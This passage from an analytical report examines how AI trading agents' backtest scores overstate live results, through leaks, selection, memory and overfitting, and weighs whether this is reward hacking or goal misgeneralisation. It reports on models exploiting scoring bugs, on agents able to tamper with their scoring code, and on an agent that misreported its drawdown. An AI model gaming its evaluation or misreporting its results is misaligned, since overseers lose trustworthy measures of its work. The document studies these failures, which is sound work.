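Here $\lambda(x)$ is the profit from information that nobody had at the time. Corrections for the number of tries assume that $\lambda$ is zero and estimate how large $\varepsilon$ could be for the luckiest candidate. A developer with five years of data would need more than $10^{1300}$ independent tries to get an expected best score of 34.7 by luck alone. The deflated ratio therefore correctly rules out luck, but it doesn't test for anything else.

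Testing on other periods doesn't expose the leak either, because it works equally well in every part of the data. The planted strategy ranks first in both halves of every split and also does well in the holdout.

A Sharpe ratio of 35 would make any reviewer suspicious, and Gencay presents it as an extreme case. Smaller leaks are easier to overlook. A leak that adds 0.05% a day to a strategy whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% raises the annual Sharpe ratio by about 0.8, which is believable. Testing the strategy on more data with the same leak then makes the false profit look more certain.

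Several projects have used research code with errors of this kind. *AutoScientist-Quant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google and the University of Cambridge, reports two in evaluation code taken from earlier work on agents. The code calculated forecast accuracy over the whole sample instead of only the test segment, and a faulty date filter caused it to score models on their own training data. The earlier systems also gave their agents feedback from the same period that the final evaluation used, so each accepted formula had already done well in the test.

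Li and colleagues fixed the code, gave agents feedback from June 2021 to June 2023, and tested them on June 2023 to May 2026. Using only their own formulas, two earlier systems trailed the CSI 300 by 2.3% and 1.6% a year after costs. The new system beat the index by 1.8% a year, but its returns varied so much that this is only about half a standard error above zero. Li and colleagues do not report results with the old code, so it is unclear how much the errors had inflated earlier scores. They also plot test returns after every round of one search. The agents never saw those returns, but the researchers did, so the same years would be a less reliable test of their next system.

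A developer can check for leaks by replacing all data after a certain date with random numbers and rerunning the strategy. If any decision before that date changes, the strategy was using future data. This detects leaks in the inputs, but not in a model's memory. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, runs a look-ahead check in separate software after the agent has finished. The check removes formulas that use future data or whose data it cannot trace.

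### Random and chronological validation days

The way a developer divides the data can also leak information. *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes tests in which agents predicted how futures contracts would rank by volatility-adjusted return over the next 20 days. The benchmark's developer, Everesteer, had removed dates and contract names from the data. The score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders.

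When validation days were chosen at random, the validation score was more than 0.2 above the private test score in 26 of 28 runs. With chronological validation, the median validation score across 115 runs was 0.009 below the private score. In runs that also had to leave a gap between groups of days, no validation score was more than 0.049 above the private score.

Overlapping returns explain the difference. The 20-day return from Monday and the 20-day return from Tuesday share 19 days. If daily returns are independent and equally variable, the correlation between two 20-day returns that start $k$ days apart is

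$$\rho_k = 1 - \frac{k}{20}$$

for $k$ up to 20, so neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.95. If a random fifth of all days go to validation, about 96% of them have at least one neighbour in the training data. The inputs on neighbouring days are also similar. A model can therefore score well by finding the most similar training day and repeating its outcome, without any ability to forecast.

A chronological split removes nearly all of this overlap, except at the boundary, where the outcomes of the last training days extend into the validation period. A gap of 20 trading days removes the rest.

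The result is plausible because the mechanism is simple, but the only account of it here is a news report. Everesteer, whose in-house system beat every agent in these evaluations, also has an interest in showing that agents' scores are unreliable. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a record of two groups of live trading agents, also advises from experience never to split market data at random.

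### A holdout that opens once

Zhang's loop divides the data into a discovery period, a validation period and a final holdout. The language model proposes rules, and fixed code tests them. A rule must pass every check, including profit after costs, profit at higher costs, and a minimum number of trades. The software also rejects near-copies of earlier rules, so a small change to one number doesn't count as a new idea.

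The holdout can be opened only once. The software writes a permanent record before it reads the data, and a crash after that still uses up the holdout. The rule is this strict because reusing a holdout turns it into another set of data to search. A worthless strategy has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, but if a developer tries 20 independent worthless strategies on the same holdout, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *Quant-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, has a similarly strict rule. An agent may test up to five strategies on the research period, and the benchmark then runs one final version on a sealed later period and returns no feedback.

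In its thirteenth run, the language model in one of Zhang's searches found a rule for selling put spreads on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100. A put option pays out if the price falls below a set level, called the strike. The seller of a put spread sells one put and buys a cheaper one with a lower strike, which limits the loss. Suppose the strikes are \$500 and \$495, and the seller receives \$0.50. The seller keeps the \$0.50 if QQQ closes above \$500 and loses \$4.50 if it closes below \$495. The rule was to sell spreads that expired the same day, only on Mondays and Tuesdays, and only when the payment was more than 10% of the distance between the strikes.

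| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 – August 2025 | August 2025 – February 2026 | February – August 2026 |
| Sharpe ratio after costs | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| Average profit, as a share of the distance between strikes | 5.69% | 4.82% | 0.52% |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |

With strikes \$5 apart, the average profit fell from about 28 cents per share in discovery to under 3 cents in the holdout. The rule still made money overall and passed eight of the nine checks, but it lost money in one half of the holdout period, and Zhang rejected it. All three tests were backtests on historical option prices.

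The high scores are less surprising given the amount of searching involved. If each of the 13 runs had tried 50 independent rules, the budget Zhang gives for his current system, the best of 650 worthless rules would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 in discovery. If earlier runs also tested rules on the same validation period, selection contributed to the score of 3.34 too.

The low holdout score is also uncertain. Each period lasted only six months, and the validation and holdout scores are about 1.5 standard errors apart. The discovery and holdout periods had more trades than Mondays and Tuesdays, so the rule must have made more than one trade on some days. Those trades depended on the same market move, so the number of trades overstates the evidence. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, treating such trades as independent made error ranges about 2.5 times too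 narrow.

A real but much smaller profit may have been behind the rule. In a separate campaign, Zhang found that selling put spreads on SPY every day was profitable on average, with 95% of trades winning before costs. The seller earns this profit in exchange for bearing losses on the first day of a sudden market fall, and the previous day's prices did not help predict those falls. A search on a short record can easily find conditions, such as particular weekdays, that happen to avoid those days.

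### Exploits that the checks first missed

Some rules that passed Zhang's early checks had profited from something other than skill. One bought call spreads on the S&P 500 overnight, a position that gains when the index rises. It had a Sharpe ratio of 2.27 in validation, but 56% of its profit came from the index's own rise. Zhang now estimates how much of each trade's return came from the market's move and requires the remainder to be profitable.

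Another way to remove the effect of the market is to compare each decision with the same decision on another share. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* replaced each share its agents bought or sold with a random one from the same sector on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 would mean no skill.

A second exploit appeared in a search of 232 simple rules for eight funds. Four rules passed the discovery stage, all based on how prices had moved over the previous 20 days. Some bought after a fall and others after a rise. If both make money, the direction of the earlier move is probably not the reason. Prices were rising throughout the period, so almost any rule that bought could profit. The three rules that reached validation failed every performance check in that stage. Zhang now examines each condition together with its opposite.

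The third exploit was a leak of future information. Of 138 hypotheses about hourly Bitcoin contracts on the prediction market Kalshi, the only one that passed used trading volume from the same window whose outcome it predicted. Trading may surge when the price makes a large move, but an agent cannot know the window's total volume until the window is over. Zhang no longer accepts as evidence any result that depends on such measures.

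The trading cost estimates were also weak. Zhang rejected two candidate strategies because they failed at twice the assumed cost, although nobody had measured the actual cost. He also used up the holdout data for one overnight strategy after measuring its costs on a single night. Costs must now be measured before a holdout test.

Roughly two dozen campaigns produced only two results that held up, both about shares. In the first, shares with a larger proportion of trading away from public exchanges had lower returns over the next 1, 5 and 20 days. The relationship was between 3.1 and 5.8 standard errors from zero and had the same sign in every year from 2021 to 2026. In the second, shares that had fallen most on days of a market-wide crash tended to recover. This result is less convincing because the test rejected the campaign's original hypothesis, which was that large moves would continue.

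Zhang presents both as research findings, not strategies, and does not say that the language model proposed either. Like Gencay, he is an independent researcher reporting on his own system. He has published the loop's code, but other researchers have to ask him for the detailed records behind the results.

### Backtests that agents build themselves

An agent that writes the backtest as well as the strategy can add its own errors. *FinCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a vague request from a simulated investor and no data. The agents had to ask for the details, find the data online, and write a backtest that used no information from after a given date. Four coding agents and a language model without tools each attempted ten tasks three times, for a total of 150 sessions.

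No session passed every check. The simulated investor was satisfied in 35 sessions, but every one of those results had a serious fault. In 29, the agent did not supply its trades or the prices, so nobody could recompute the returns. In 15, the agent had used data from after the cutoff or recorded trades before the signals meant to trigger them. In 15, it had built a different strategy from the one the investor wanted. Some sessions had more than one of these faults. One agent reported a maximum fall of 18.96% from its portfolio's peak, but its own records showed a fall of 21.91%, which broke the investor's 20% limit.

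The failure rate partly reflects strict grading and tight time limits. Almost every session failed two completeness checks, and without those checks two of the 150 would have passed. The agents also hit the five-minute limit in 70% of their turns. Of the 120 sessions with coding agents, 63 passed the check that trades came after signals. Not all of the other 57 used future data, because an agent that delivered nothing to check also failed, as the model without tools did every time.

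These agents were asked to build a specified strategy and were not rewarded for higher profit, so their mistakes are not reward hacking. But if a developer ran a hundred such backtests and kept the most profitable, the chosen strategy could easily be one that had accidentally used future prices. The selection would then reward an ordinary bug for inflating the backtest profit, which serves as the proxy reward.

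One agent learned to avoid the errors when Cao and colleagues gave it a lasting memory and feedback after each session. It passed all ten tasks after a median of 34.5 sessions per task. Passing the same checks after so many attempts is weaker evidence of reliability than passing a new task on the first attempt.

### Selecting a flaw and looking for one

The flaws in these studies seem to have raised scores through selection or human error, not because an agent sought them out. Gencay planted his leaking strategy himself. People wrote the faulty evaluation code that Li and colleagues corrected. Zhang's Bitcoin rule passed because the permitted measures included volume from the wrong window, which happened to fit the outcomes. The news report on Everesteer does not describe any agent choosing random validation days to raise its score. Agents did introduce errors in FinCosmos, but the delivered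 files cannot show whether any error was deliberate.

An agent looking for a flaw might read the scoring code, notice that a date filter was broken, and write a strategy that exploited it. METR has reported language models exploiting scoring bugs this way in other kinds of tasks. The backtest score would be equally high whether or not the agent had looked for the flaw, so a researcher would need the agent's full log, including which files it opened and whether it mentioned the bug before using it.

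Agents that can write code have more opportunity to interfere with the code that scores them. An early version of Zhang's loop accepted Python programs from the model and needed elaborate protections to contain them. He replaced the programs with a fixed vocabulary of measures and trades, as Gencay did, so the model can no longer interfere with the scoring code. A loop can still select a flawed measure if the developer included one in the vocabulary.

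## Backtests compared with later and live results

Even a holdout that a developer uses only once consists of past prices and simulated trades. Another way to check a backtest is to track how the strategy performs after its design is final. Researchers have done this for hundreds of strategies at a time, which helps because a single strategy's later record is usually too short to judge.

### Algorithms on Quantopian

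Quantopian was a website where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. For 888 of these algorithms, *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtest with at least six months of simulated results on later data. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, equivalent to a correlation below 0.16.

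Much of this weakness could come from the short test. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. Suppose every author had written one algorithm, backtested it once on five years of data and made no changes afterward, so that there was no overfitting. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3, the backtests would still explain only about 1.3% of the variation in six-month results.

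A second finding is better evidence of overfitting. The more an algorithm had been backtested, the further its later results fell short of its backtest, as the formula for the best of many tries predicts. The researchers could measure this because they all worked for Quantopian and could see how much backtesting each algorithm's author had done, which outsiders almost never know.

A backtest's volatility and worst drawdown predicted later results better than its Sharpe ratio did. A machine-learning model that combined many features of a backtest explained 17% of the variation in later results among algorithms that were not used to train it.

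### Strategies sold by banks

Investment banks sell rule-based "alternative beta" strategies, which aim to profit from effects such as momentum or the cheapness of some shares, and usually include a backtest in the sales material. In *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2017), Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez compared the backtests of 215 such strategies from 15 banks with their results after launch. The backtests covered 10.7 years on average and the live records 4.6 years. Clients could invest in the strategies after launch, but the live figures are the returns of the strategies, not of clients' accounts.

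According to LeCompte's summary in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, the median Sharpe ratio of 215 strategies was 1.20 in backtests and 0.31 live. The median decline in a strategy's ratio was 73%. Only 18 strategies did at least as well live as in the backtest, although about half should have if the backtests had been unbiased.

Another 65 had negative live ratios, but chance could explain most of these. If every strategy had a true ratio of 0.31 and a live record of 4.6 years, about 54 would still have had negative live ratios.

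The market crash of 2008–2009 could have caused the fall, so the researchers also compared only the last three years of each backtest with the first three years after launch. The median fall in this comparison was 62%, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). It would probably have been larger if the data had included losing strategies that banks had already withdrawn. *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace* gives a fall of 90% for retired strategies and 73% for comparable ones still running, both larger than the 50% that investors typically allow for.

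LeCompte points out that markets may have adapted to the strategies, so overfitting may not explain the whole decline. But the Sharpe ratios of the most complex strategies fell by about 30 percentage points more than those of the simplest, which is evidence for overfitting because complex strategies have more settings to fit to past data. If competition had been the main cause, the simple strategies should have declined more, since competitors erode the profits from simple, well-known rules fastest.

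Selection alone probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 1.20 to 0.31. Suppose the banks chose among candidates whose true ratios were normally distributed around zero. For selection to turn a ratio of 1.20 in a 10.7-year backtest into 0.31 afterward, the true ratios would need a standard deviation of about 0.18. To find a backtested ratio as high as 1.20, a bank would then have to pick each product from roughly 1,500 independent versions. A computer can easily run that many backtests, but many of the versions would be near-copies of one another.

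### The year before launch

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, studied 1,726 strategies that ten financial institutions marketed between 2009 and 2025, rescaling their returns to a volatility of 10% a year. The strategies returned an average of 4.1% in the 12 months before launch, when the results were still backtests, and 1.0% in the 12 months after. The Sharpe ratio fell from 0.41 to 0.10. These figures leave out transaction costs, so investors would have earned less.

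Strategies with better backtests tended to earn more after launch, but this relationship almost vanished once Liu subtracted the average return of other strategies of the same type, such as momentum or carry (holding assets that pay more than they cost to fund). The good backtests mostly reflected a type of strategy that had been doing well.

Liu found that returns fell by over four percentage points more for strategies launched after the best conditions for their type than for those launched after the worst. As an illustration, suppose carry strategies earn 2% a year over the long run but earned 6% in the past year, and a bank launches one whose backtest shows 7% for that year. Six of those seven percentage points come from conditions that helped every carry strategy, and four of the six are unlikely to last.

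This resembles the cryptocurrency agents that looked skilled because prices were rising. The comparison may be flawed because the peer averages include returns from other strategies' backtests. If banks had all overfitted the same years in the same way, the averages would be inflated too, and shared overfitting would look like favourable conditions. Liu reports almost identical results when the averages include only strategies that were already live, which makes shared overfitting a less likely explanation.

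People designed most of the strategies in these three studies, though computers may have chosen many of the settings. The results therefore measure what happens when people select strategies by backtest, rather than when an agent learns directly from the reward. A neural network can fit past prices more closely than a person adjusting a few settings can, so its later results could well fall further short of its backtest, but these studies can't show whether they do.

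### The dispute over K1

The K1 fund is a rare case in which court filings describe the live losses of a system said to learn from data. According to *AI-powered investments* (2019), a description of the filings by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the investment manager Tyndaris agreed in 2017 to run an account for a client called VWM. The K1 system would read news and social media, predict market sentiment and generate all the trading signals. Tyndaris said K1 had undergone extensive backtesting and live testing.

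Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, reported that the man behind the investment, Samathur Li Kin-kan, had received simulations showing double-digit returns. He and the head of Tyndaris disagreed about how thorough the backtesting had been. Li eventually let K1 trade \$2.5 billion, with \$250 million of it his own cash and the rest borrowed from Citigroup.

Trading began in December 2017. The account lost about \$22 million, including \$20 million on 14 February 2018, and VWM demanded that trading stop. Tyndaris sued for about \$3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. VWM's lawyers argued that the stop-loss order that led to the February loss would not have been triggered if K1 had been as sophisticated as Tyndaris claimed. These are the two sides' allegations, not court findings.

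The losses were real money, but they are weak evidence about K1's skill. A loss of \$20 million is 8% of Li's cash and 0.8% of \$2.5 billion. US share indices often move that much in a day, so an account of that size could lose as much through an ordinary bad bet. A few months of trading is also too short to show that K1 had no edge. To call this reward hacking, one would need to know how K1 learned, how many versions its developers had tried and whether the simulated profits came from chance patterns or errors. The published accounts of the dispute don't establish any of this.

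### Contests between language models

Recent live trials mostly involve language models, partly because a model trading at current prices cannot remember the outcome. The best-known is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes four contests in which eight models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, each received \$10,000 to trade US technology shares for two weeks. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* describes the arena as using real capital.

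Together the models lost about a third of their money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. If each result were an independent coin toss, the chance of six or fewer profits would be about 0.03%. But the results weren't independent. The models in a contest traded the same group of shares over the same fortnight, so one bad fortnight could make most of them lose money.

Trading costs also make the odds worse than even, and some of the models traded a lot. In the contest where models could see their rivals' performance, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and had the best result of all 32. Alibaba's Qwen, given the same prompt, made 1,418 trades. If every trade had been worth \$10,000 and cost 0.045%, Grok would have paid about \$700 and Qwen about \$6,400, well over half its starting money. The actual trades may have been smaller, but an agent that trades as often as Qwen needs very good forecasts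 to break even.

Grok's win is weak evidence that it trades better than the others. Over two weeks, the best of eight agents with no skill would be expected to have an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 7 by chance. Bloomberg also cites the blog Flat Circle, which looked at 11 trading arenas. Every arena had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two of them.

In May 2026, Nof1 was preparing a second season in which models could search the web, think for longer and take several steps before trading. Its founder, Jay Azhang, said that language models need a lot of supporting software to have any chance of making money. Nof1 has a commercial interest in that view because its main business is a system for building trading agents, although the losses are unlikely to attract customers.

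*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in simulated trading at current prices. The models received only their holdings, current prices and a set of tools, and had to find any other information themselves. They traded the Nasdaq-100, 50 large companies listed in Shanghai, and ten cryptocurrencies. Most had poor returns and managed risk badly. Fan and colleagues report that beating the market was easier in US shares than in Chinese ones, which they attribute to the US market's liquidity and the greater influence of government policy in China. The test covered only six models and one period, so the difference could also come from how the two groups of shares happened to move.

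Individual experiments are even harder to interpret. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* follows a software engineer whose Claude-based agent gained about 7% in 30 days of simulated trading, with drawdowns of up to 22%, while the S&P 500 gained 4.5%. The engineer said that anyone could do the same with luck. He also gave the agent about \$30 to bet on Kalshi. It won about 60% of its bets on the price of Bitcoin but eventually lost all the money.

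### Six months of production trading

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* provides the largest record, covering two groups of language-model agents that the DX Research Group ran for its users. In the first, called DX Terminal Pro, agents traded real cryptocurrency in 3,505 accounts for 21 days in February and March 2026. Every agent used the same Qwen model and chose among 12 memecoins, tokens created largely as jokes or for speculation. The median account ended with 49% of its starting value, and 16% of accounts made a profit. Owners still withdrew 92% of all the cryptocurrency they had deposited, so the typical account seems to have done much worse than all the accounts combined.

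It was hard to make money in this market. Each purchase or sale cost 2.3%, so buying a token and selling it at the same price lost about 4.5%. The organisers also occasionally removed the weakest token. The agents tended to make the same trades at the same time, and on one day 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour.

The second group began trading in June 2026 on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, using contracts that follow the price of an asset and allow borrowing. Most of these accounts were simulated at current prices, and a few used real money. By late July they had lost \$217,000. Without fees the loss would have been \$148,000, so fees explain only about a third of it. The simulation left out slippage and the cost of holding positions, both of which would probably have increased the losses.

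Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The researchers took the human sample from a leaderboard, which may have favoured people who trade well. Four days is also a very short test period, regardless of the number of trades.

The record is more informative about how the agents lost money. Their median position was five times the money staked on it in both calm and volatile markets. The median return per position fell from −0.11% in the calmest sixth of cases to −0.98% in the most volatile sixth. About 43% of positions were up at least 3% at some point in their first day, but half of those closed at a loss.

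A backtest applied 16 exit rules to the agents' recorded positions. The best rule, which automatically sold after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points. That figure will be somewhat too high because the rule was picked from 16 tested on the same positions. Even with this bias, none of the 16 rules made the agents profitable.

The researchers also measured how much of an agent's result was luck. They ran agents with identical instructions on schedules 15 minutes apart, and in one pair the first lost \$88 while the other gained \$21. When they gave three leading models 416 recorded situations, they found no difference in the quality of the models' decisions. These results make it even harder to infer skill from a model's rank in a short contest. The DX Research Group builds trading agents, so it had reason to hope for better results. It has also withdrawn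 three of its own earlier claims.

Another company reported more favourable results for its own agents. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) followed four agents through 2,627 positions between February and August 2026. About 18% of the positions involved real orders, and the rest were simulated at current prices. The average profit was 0.05% per position after a fee of 0.09%. An extra cost of 0.025% on each purchase and sale would have eliminated that profit.

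The average gains and losses in Naja and colleagues' data imply a standard deviation of at least 1.35% per position. If the positions were independent, the profit was at most 1.9 standard errors above zero. But many positions depended on the same market moves. If that dependence makes the error ranges 2.5 times too narrow, as it did in the DX record, the profit was less than one standard error above zero. The best agent averaged 0.84% on 178 positions, but it was the best of four, and the same adjustment puts its profit at about one standard error above zero. Naja and colleagues state that the results do not prove a lasting edge. Their main claim is that the agents followed their rules, and the unprofitable agent did so too.

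### What a losing trial can show

Most of these trials used general-purpose models that had not been trained on market returns. Developers wrote prompts and settings for them and connected them to a market. There was usually no backtest of the same agent to compare with the live result. A loss by such an agent suggests that its edge, if it had one, was too small to cover its costs. It doesn't show that the agent had learned to exploit a pattern in past data that later stopped working, because the agent had never been rewarded for profit on that data.

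To observe patterns learned from past data failing in live markets, a researcher would need an agent trained or selected on past returns, a record of how many versions the developer tried, and live results from the same version, unchanged, with costs counted the same way. The DX Research Group plans to train models by reinforcement learning on its past trading records, which could make this comparison possible.

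Live trials are better at showing how an agent behaves than whether it can forecast, which takes far longer to establish. A few days are enough to see that an agent trades a hundred times a day, or borrows as much in a volatile market as in a calm one. If the orders are real, live trials also replace assumed costs with measured ones.

### How long a live record must be

Since the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio over $y$ years is about $1/\sqrt{y}$, distinguishing a true ratio $S$ from zero takes about

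$$y = \left(\frac{z_\alpha + z_\beta}{S}\right)^2$$

years of data. For the usual test at the 5% level, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96. The other term depends on how often the test should succeed when the edge is real. It is 0 for a 50% chance and 0.84 for an 80% chance.

If the true ratio is 0.5, a test needs (1.96 / 0.5)², or 15.4, years to have a 50% chance of detecting the edge. An 80% chance takes 31.4 years.

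| True Sharpe ratio | Years for a 50% chance of detection | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.4 | 31.4 |
| 1.0 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A six-month trial has an even chance of detecting an agent's edge only if its true annualized Sharpe ratio is about 2.8. This calculation assumes that returns are independent and that a single agent was chosen before the trial. If the agent is chosen afterwards because it won a contest, detecting an edge requires a longer record.

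The more a backtest overstates a strategy's performance, the sooner live trading can refute it. If a developer claims a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 and the true ratio is zero, a live record has a 50% chance of ruling out 1.5 after 1.7 years and an 80% chance after 3.5 years.

Combining unrelated strategies also shortens the time a test needs. Sixteen uncorrelated strategies with equal volatility, each with a ratio of 0.5, have a combined ratio of 2.0, which a test would have an even chance of detecting in about a year. Running hundreds of copies of a language model does not shorten the test in this way if the copies make similar trades. In DX Terminal Pro, the average overlap between the holdings of two accounts rose from 30% to 47% over three weeks.

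Testing a single agent with a modest edge would mean keeping its model, prompt and rules unchanged for fifteen years or more, and the pattern it traded on could fade before the test ended.

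## What the cases share and where they differ

In most of the eight cases, a strategy's score on past or simulated prices overstated what it later earned. The cases differ in what raised the score, and therefore in whether more data would have helped.

| Case | What raised the score | Training, selection or memory | Would more data have helped? | How tested | Worse than a simple benchmark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
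| Rules fitted to random prices | Chance patterns | Selection | Yes, by exposing the luck | New artificial prices | No better than cash on average |
| Rules evolved by genetic algorithms | Chance patterns, and real ones that were weak or later faded | Selection | Only against chance patterns | Later historical data; other currencies | Shares: yes. Currencies: no |
| Market-making and execution agents | Risk left out of the reward, other programs' reactions, memorised prices | Training | Only against memorised prices | Later historical data; simulated markets | Execution agents: no |
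| Cryptocurrency agents | Market direction | Training and selection | Only data from other kinds of market | Later historical data | Four of five: yes |
| Language models trained on returns or labels | Lucky picks; labels that ignored the size of moves | Training | Probably for returns, not for labels | Later historical data; another market | Higher return than the index, lower Sharpe ratio |
| Language models that remember | Recalled outcomes | Memory | Only data from after the cutoff | Historical data before and after the cutoff | Usually |
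| Research agents | Chance patterns, leaked data, rising prices | Selection | Only against chance patterns | Later historical data | Mostly yes |
| Strategies followed after launch, and live language models | Chance patterns and favourable conditions; unknown for most live agents | Selection, mostly by people | Partly | Later data, current prices and real money | Most contest agents did worse than cash |

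Comparing agents with a simple benchmark revealed more than checking whether they made money. The agent that returned 195% on Nasdaq-100 shares still trailed a passive portfolio. In Wang's earnings study, buying before every announcement earned 18.1 basis points per trade after costs, almost all of it in 2020. Most of the agents in that study made much the same bet, and none did significantly better. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, a trend-following rule made more than every agent.

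The currency rules and the execution agents are exceptions, since both beat their benchmarks on later historical data. The execution agents' task was easier in one way, because they only had to carry out a sale cheaply rather than find a profitable trade.

More data of the same kind helps only against chance patterns, not against a leak or a change in the market's direction.

Memory is unusual because an agent can use it without any search or further training. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark that controls for memory, a language model that received no market data still placed orders when it saw real share names, but held cash when the researchers hid them. Its median return with the names was −0.16%, so the model traded on its associations with the names without making a profit.

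### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention algorithmic trading as a field where reward hacking could be catastrophic. By their definition, a proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises its expected value and lowers that of the true reward. In symbols, there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

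$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward.

Suppose strategy A holds an index fund that returned 6% a year in a backtest and has an expected future return of 5%. Strategy B trades on a calendar pattern that arose by chance. It returned 11% in the backtest, but its expected future return after costs is −1%. Switching from A to B raises the proxy (backtest return) by five percentage points and lowers the true reward (expected future return) by six, so the backtest is hackable.

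If B's expected return were 5.5%, the backtest would still overstate it by a factor of two, but switching to B would be the right choice. B would be overfitted, but this pair of strategies would not make the backtest hackable, because the definition depends on how the two rewards rank strategies, not on how much the rewards differ.

If prices follow a random walk and there are no trading costs, every strategy has an expected profit of zero, so no change of strategy can lower it. If the designer cares only about expected profit, the backtest is then not hackable, however large the profits a search finds in past data. With trading costs, a strategy that trades has a lower expected profit than holding cash, so a search that selects one lowers expected profit.

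El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, make a similar distinction between weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal in the weak form and harmful to it in the strong form. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values.

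Extreme gaps between backtested and expected returns are easy to produce in trading. Suppose a strategy gains 1% in most months but loses 30% in one month out of 24 on average. Its expected return is about −0.3% a month. Yet it has a 60% chance of getting through a year without a loss, and a backtest of such a year would show a steady gain of almost 13%. The harder developers search for high Sharpe ratios, the more likely they are to find a strategy like this.

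Skalse and colleagues also prove that hackability is very hard to avoid. If an agent may choose among all possible policies, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Past profit will almost never rank every policy as future profit does, so nearly every backtest is hackable, including those whose winners go on to do well. They stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking, and conclude that developers have to limit either the policies an agent can choose or how hard it optimises. Some builders of research agents limited the policies by adopting fixed vocabularies.

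The definition does not obviously apply to trading, because it compares two reward functions in one environment, while a backtest and live trading look more like one reward function, profit, in two environments. One way to make it fit is to treat the backtest as a reward function that assigns each action in each situation its average recorded profit. Suppose buying on the eve of Friday the 13th earned 0.4% on average over eight recorded occasions, but its expected profit after costs is −0.02%. Training on that record has much the same effect as training in the real market with an incorrect reward of 0.4% for the trade. Much of the disagreement over the name is about which of these descriptions is more useful.

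### Overfitting, reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation

The argument for calling the failure "overfitting" is that profit after costs and risk is the right reward, and the only problem is the size of the sample. Statisticians already use that name and have tools for the problem, such as the minimum backtest length. A useful way to distinguish overfitting from reward hacking is to ask whether unlimited data from the same market would fix the failure. It would fix an agent that fits chance patterns. In the artificial market used to train execution agents, the gap between training and test performance nearly vanished with 100,000 samples. More practice would not have fixed the boat that circled the lagoon, because circling did score more points. Someone who calls both failures reward hacking may waste time rewriting a reward that was already correct.

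The argument for calling this "reward hacking" is that the agent is rewarded for a proxy, historical performance, just as points were a proxy for finishing the race. Sun and Lyuu write that a trader wants the configuration that performs best on future prices, but can only search for the one that performs best on historical prices. Unlimited data would remove the difference, but each market has only one past, so the agent is always rewarded partly for fitting the accidents in that past. Optimising harder also makes the problem worse, as it does in other cases of reward hacking. On Quantopian, the algorithms that had been backtested most fell furthest short of their backtests.

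This second argument may be too broad. Any model that fits its training data too closely has maximised a score that stands in for performance on new data, so all overfitting would count as reward hacking. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* raises a similar objection to treating selection on a noisy measure as a case of Goodhart's law, because including it makes the definition very broad. Sun and colleagues trained a model on market returns and call its failure reward hacking, a term they explain at one point as "overfitting to noise".

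A third possibility is goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use this name when an agent remains capable in a new environment but seems to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where the only reward came from reaching a coin, and always put the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The reward had been correct throughout training, but running to the end had always earned it.

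An agent that trains in a rising market and learns to stay invested looks like a case of goal misgeneralization. Its reward for profit was correct, and staying invested earned that reward until prices fell. But *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the model still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, for instance after a little further training. Otherwise, the paper calls it a capability failure. The cryptocurrency agents probably don't meet this condition, because there is not much evidence that they could have traded a falling market well with a little more training.

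Agents that memorise a price history fit the concept of goal misgeneralisation even less well. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and that agents without such training tend to memorise sequences of actions.

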